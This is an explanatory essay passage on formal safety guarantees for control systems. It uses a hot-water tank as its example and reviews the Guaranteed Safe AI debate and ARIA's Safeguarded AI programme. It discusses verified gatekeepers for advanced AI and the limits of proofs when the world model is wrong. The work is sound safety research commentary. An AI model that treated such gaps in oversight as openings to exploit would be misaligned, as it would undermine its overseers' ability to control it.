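The third remedy is to update the model. If measurements show that each kilowatt adds between 0.024 and 0.026 °C a second, engineers can put the upper figure into the filter and recover some of the capacity that a wider margin would waste. The old proof doesn't cover the updated model, so software has to recompute the filter or shield. If the range came from a statistical estimate with 95 per cent confidence, the new guarantee holds with at most 95 per cent confidence.

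Automatic updates can be wrong or come too late. Limescale on the thermometer slows its response, so the recorded temperature rises are too small. An update based on them would underestimate the heater's strength, and the filter would allow more power. As an example of a late update, suppose the tank's inlet takes three seconds to close and turns out to deliver three litres a second instead of two. The highest level from which the backup can prevent an overflow then drops from 94 litres to 91. If the tank is already at 93 litres and still filling when the update arrives, no command can prevent an overflow. A cautious design lets software tighten the limits by itself but requires an engineer's approval to loosen them.

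### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Whether anyone can write good enough rules and models is now part of a wider dispute about AI safety. On one side, Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. These correspond to a control system's plant model, specification and checker, but the proposal also covers power grids, laboratories and other parts of society.

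Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, where the guarantees would have to hold. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal errors but proved nothing about the landing itself. He also argued that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough, for instance the state of a human body that a new virus might infect.

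Nora Ammann, who worked on a British research programme based on the proposal and now directs it, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued mainly that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that states only that the temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and it doesn't require complete knowledge of the starting conditions. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Ammann also proposed monitoring the system during operation and switching to a backup if observations stopped matching the model.

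An imprecise model can still be useful if it allows for the range of things the plant might do. The tank's shield, for example, assumes an inflow of one or two litres a second without predicting which. But the more possibilities a model includes, the fewer actions software can prove safe with it. If the engineers also allowed for a burst main that delivers 50 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the inlet whenever the water was above a very low level, or forbid opening it altogether.

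Critics and defenders also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson took its supporters to be claiming a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so a guarantee could be that harm has at most a 1 per cent chance. That is a fair correction, though it doesn't remove the problem with the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the real world fits the model and the specification, and $\delta$ the probability that it doesn't. Then

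$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If the proof limits the probability of failure to one in a million ($\varepsilon$) but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong ($\delta$), the overall limit is about 1 per cent. A better proof lowers only $\varepsilon$. Estimating $\delta$ takes tests, operating experience and judgement, the methods that the proof was meant to improve on.

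The two sides disagree most about biology. Ammann suggests that a virus could be shown to be harmless without simulating a whole body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. She accepts that this would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even the smaller calculation requires reliable predictions for an enormous number of protein pairs, including proteins that nobody has seen before. The rule would also miss DNA sequences that are dangerous without entering cells as a virus, such as those that code for a toxin.

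Another objection is that AI will not make the work much easier until AI itself has become dangerous. Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. There is now more evidence about proofs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol. The same system also found the known flaws in older versions. People still supplied input and reviewed the work at key stages. Code largely defines how software behaves, so the project is little evidence about models of physical equipment. Ye and Yin's rule-translation results are more relevant to Dickson's doubt, and they suggest that AI can already help a good deal with specifications as long as somebody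 knows what they should contain.

### What ARIA's programme has changed

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", which would apply symbolic primacy on a much larger scale.

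In April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, aimed to use many learning controllers to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The team's leader said the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main obstacle to industrial use.

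ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025 it dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main field for demonstrations, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The first-phase projects were to run until their planned end, and a few could be extended.

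In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that £18 million moved from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and physical control remains a later goal.

The results ARIA has described from the physical side are still early. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and began work with industrial partners. In its account of the programme, ARIA does not mention any plant that runs under one of the proposed guarantees. A funding call for verified security software, and for teams to attack it, closed on 1 July 2026.

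ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change does not show that modelling physical plants failed. But it postpones the demonstration that would do most to settle the dispute. The new focus has a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software running on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. As with the Mars rover, the proofs covered only the software, not the flight.

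### Bounded plants and open environments

Most of the critics' examples involve biology, human minds or the whole internet, and their objections apply much less to a hot-water tank. Sensors can measure the few quantities that make up the tank's state, so incomplete starting conditions are a manageable problem. Engineers can write a model of the tank by hand without waiting for better AI. They can also list the usual ways such a tank hurts people, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

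Engineers can even change the plant to fit the model. If the model assumes that at most two litres a second flow in, a flow restrictor in the inlet pipe can enforce that limit for any pump up to a known pressure. A circuit breaker similarly limits how much power the heater can draw for long, but no such device limits what a new virus does in a human body.

The tank's rules can still be wrong, as with the uncovered heating element, and the proof may not match the installed machine if a technician has fitted another heater or changed a setting. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to show that a proof belongs to a particular system. A digital signature can confirm which program is running, but someone still has to measure the heater's power.

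Ammann likewise recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but considers it a poor fit for chatbots, chaotic processes and problems that depend on what individual people do. Large groups can be predictable on average, so a grid operator doesn't need to know when each household will boil a kettle. But this works only if people act more or less independently. In Britain, electricity demand has jumped when millions of viewers put the kettle on at the end of a popular television programme, and the operator has to plan for these surges.

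Many control systems fall between the tank and the open world. A warehouse robot behind a locked fence works in a bounded plant. If people walk through the warehouse, the model has to assume a maximum speed for them, and some will exceed it by running. Engineers can then raise the assumed maximum, which makes the robot slower, or restore the boundary with a gate that stops the robot when the gate opens. A public road has no such gate, and a guarantee that a car will never collide depends on assumptions about other drivers that nobody can enforce.
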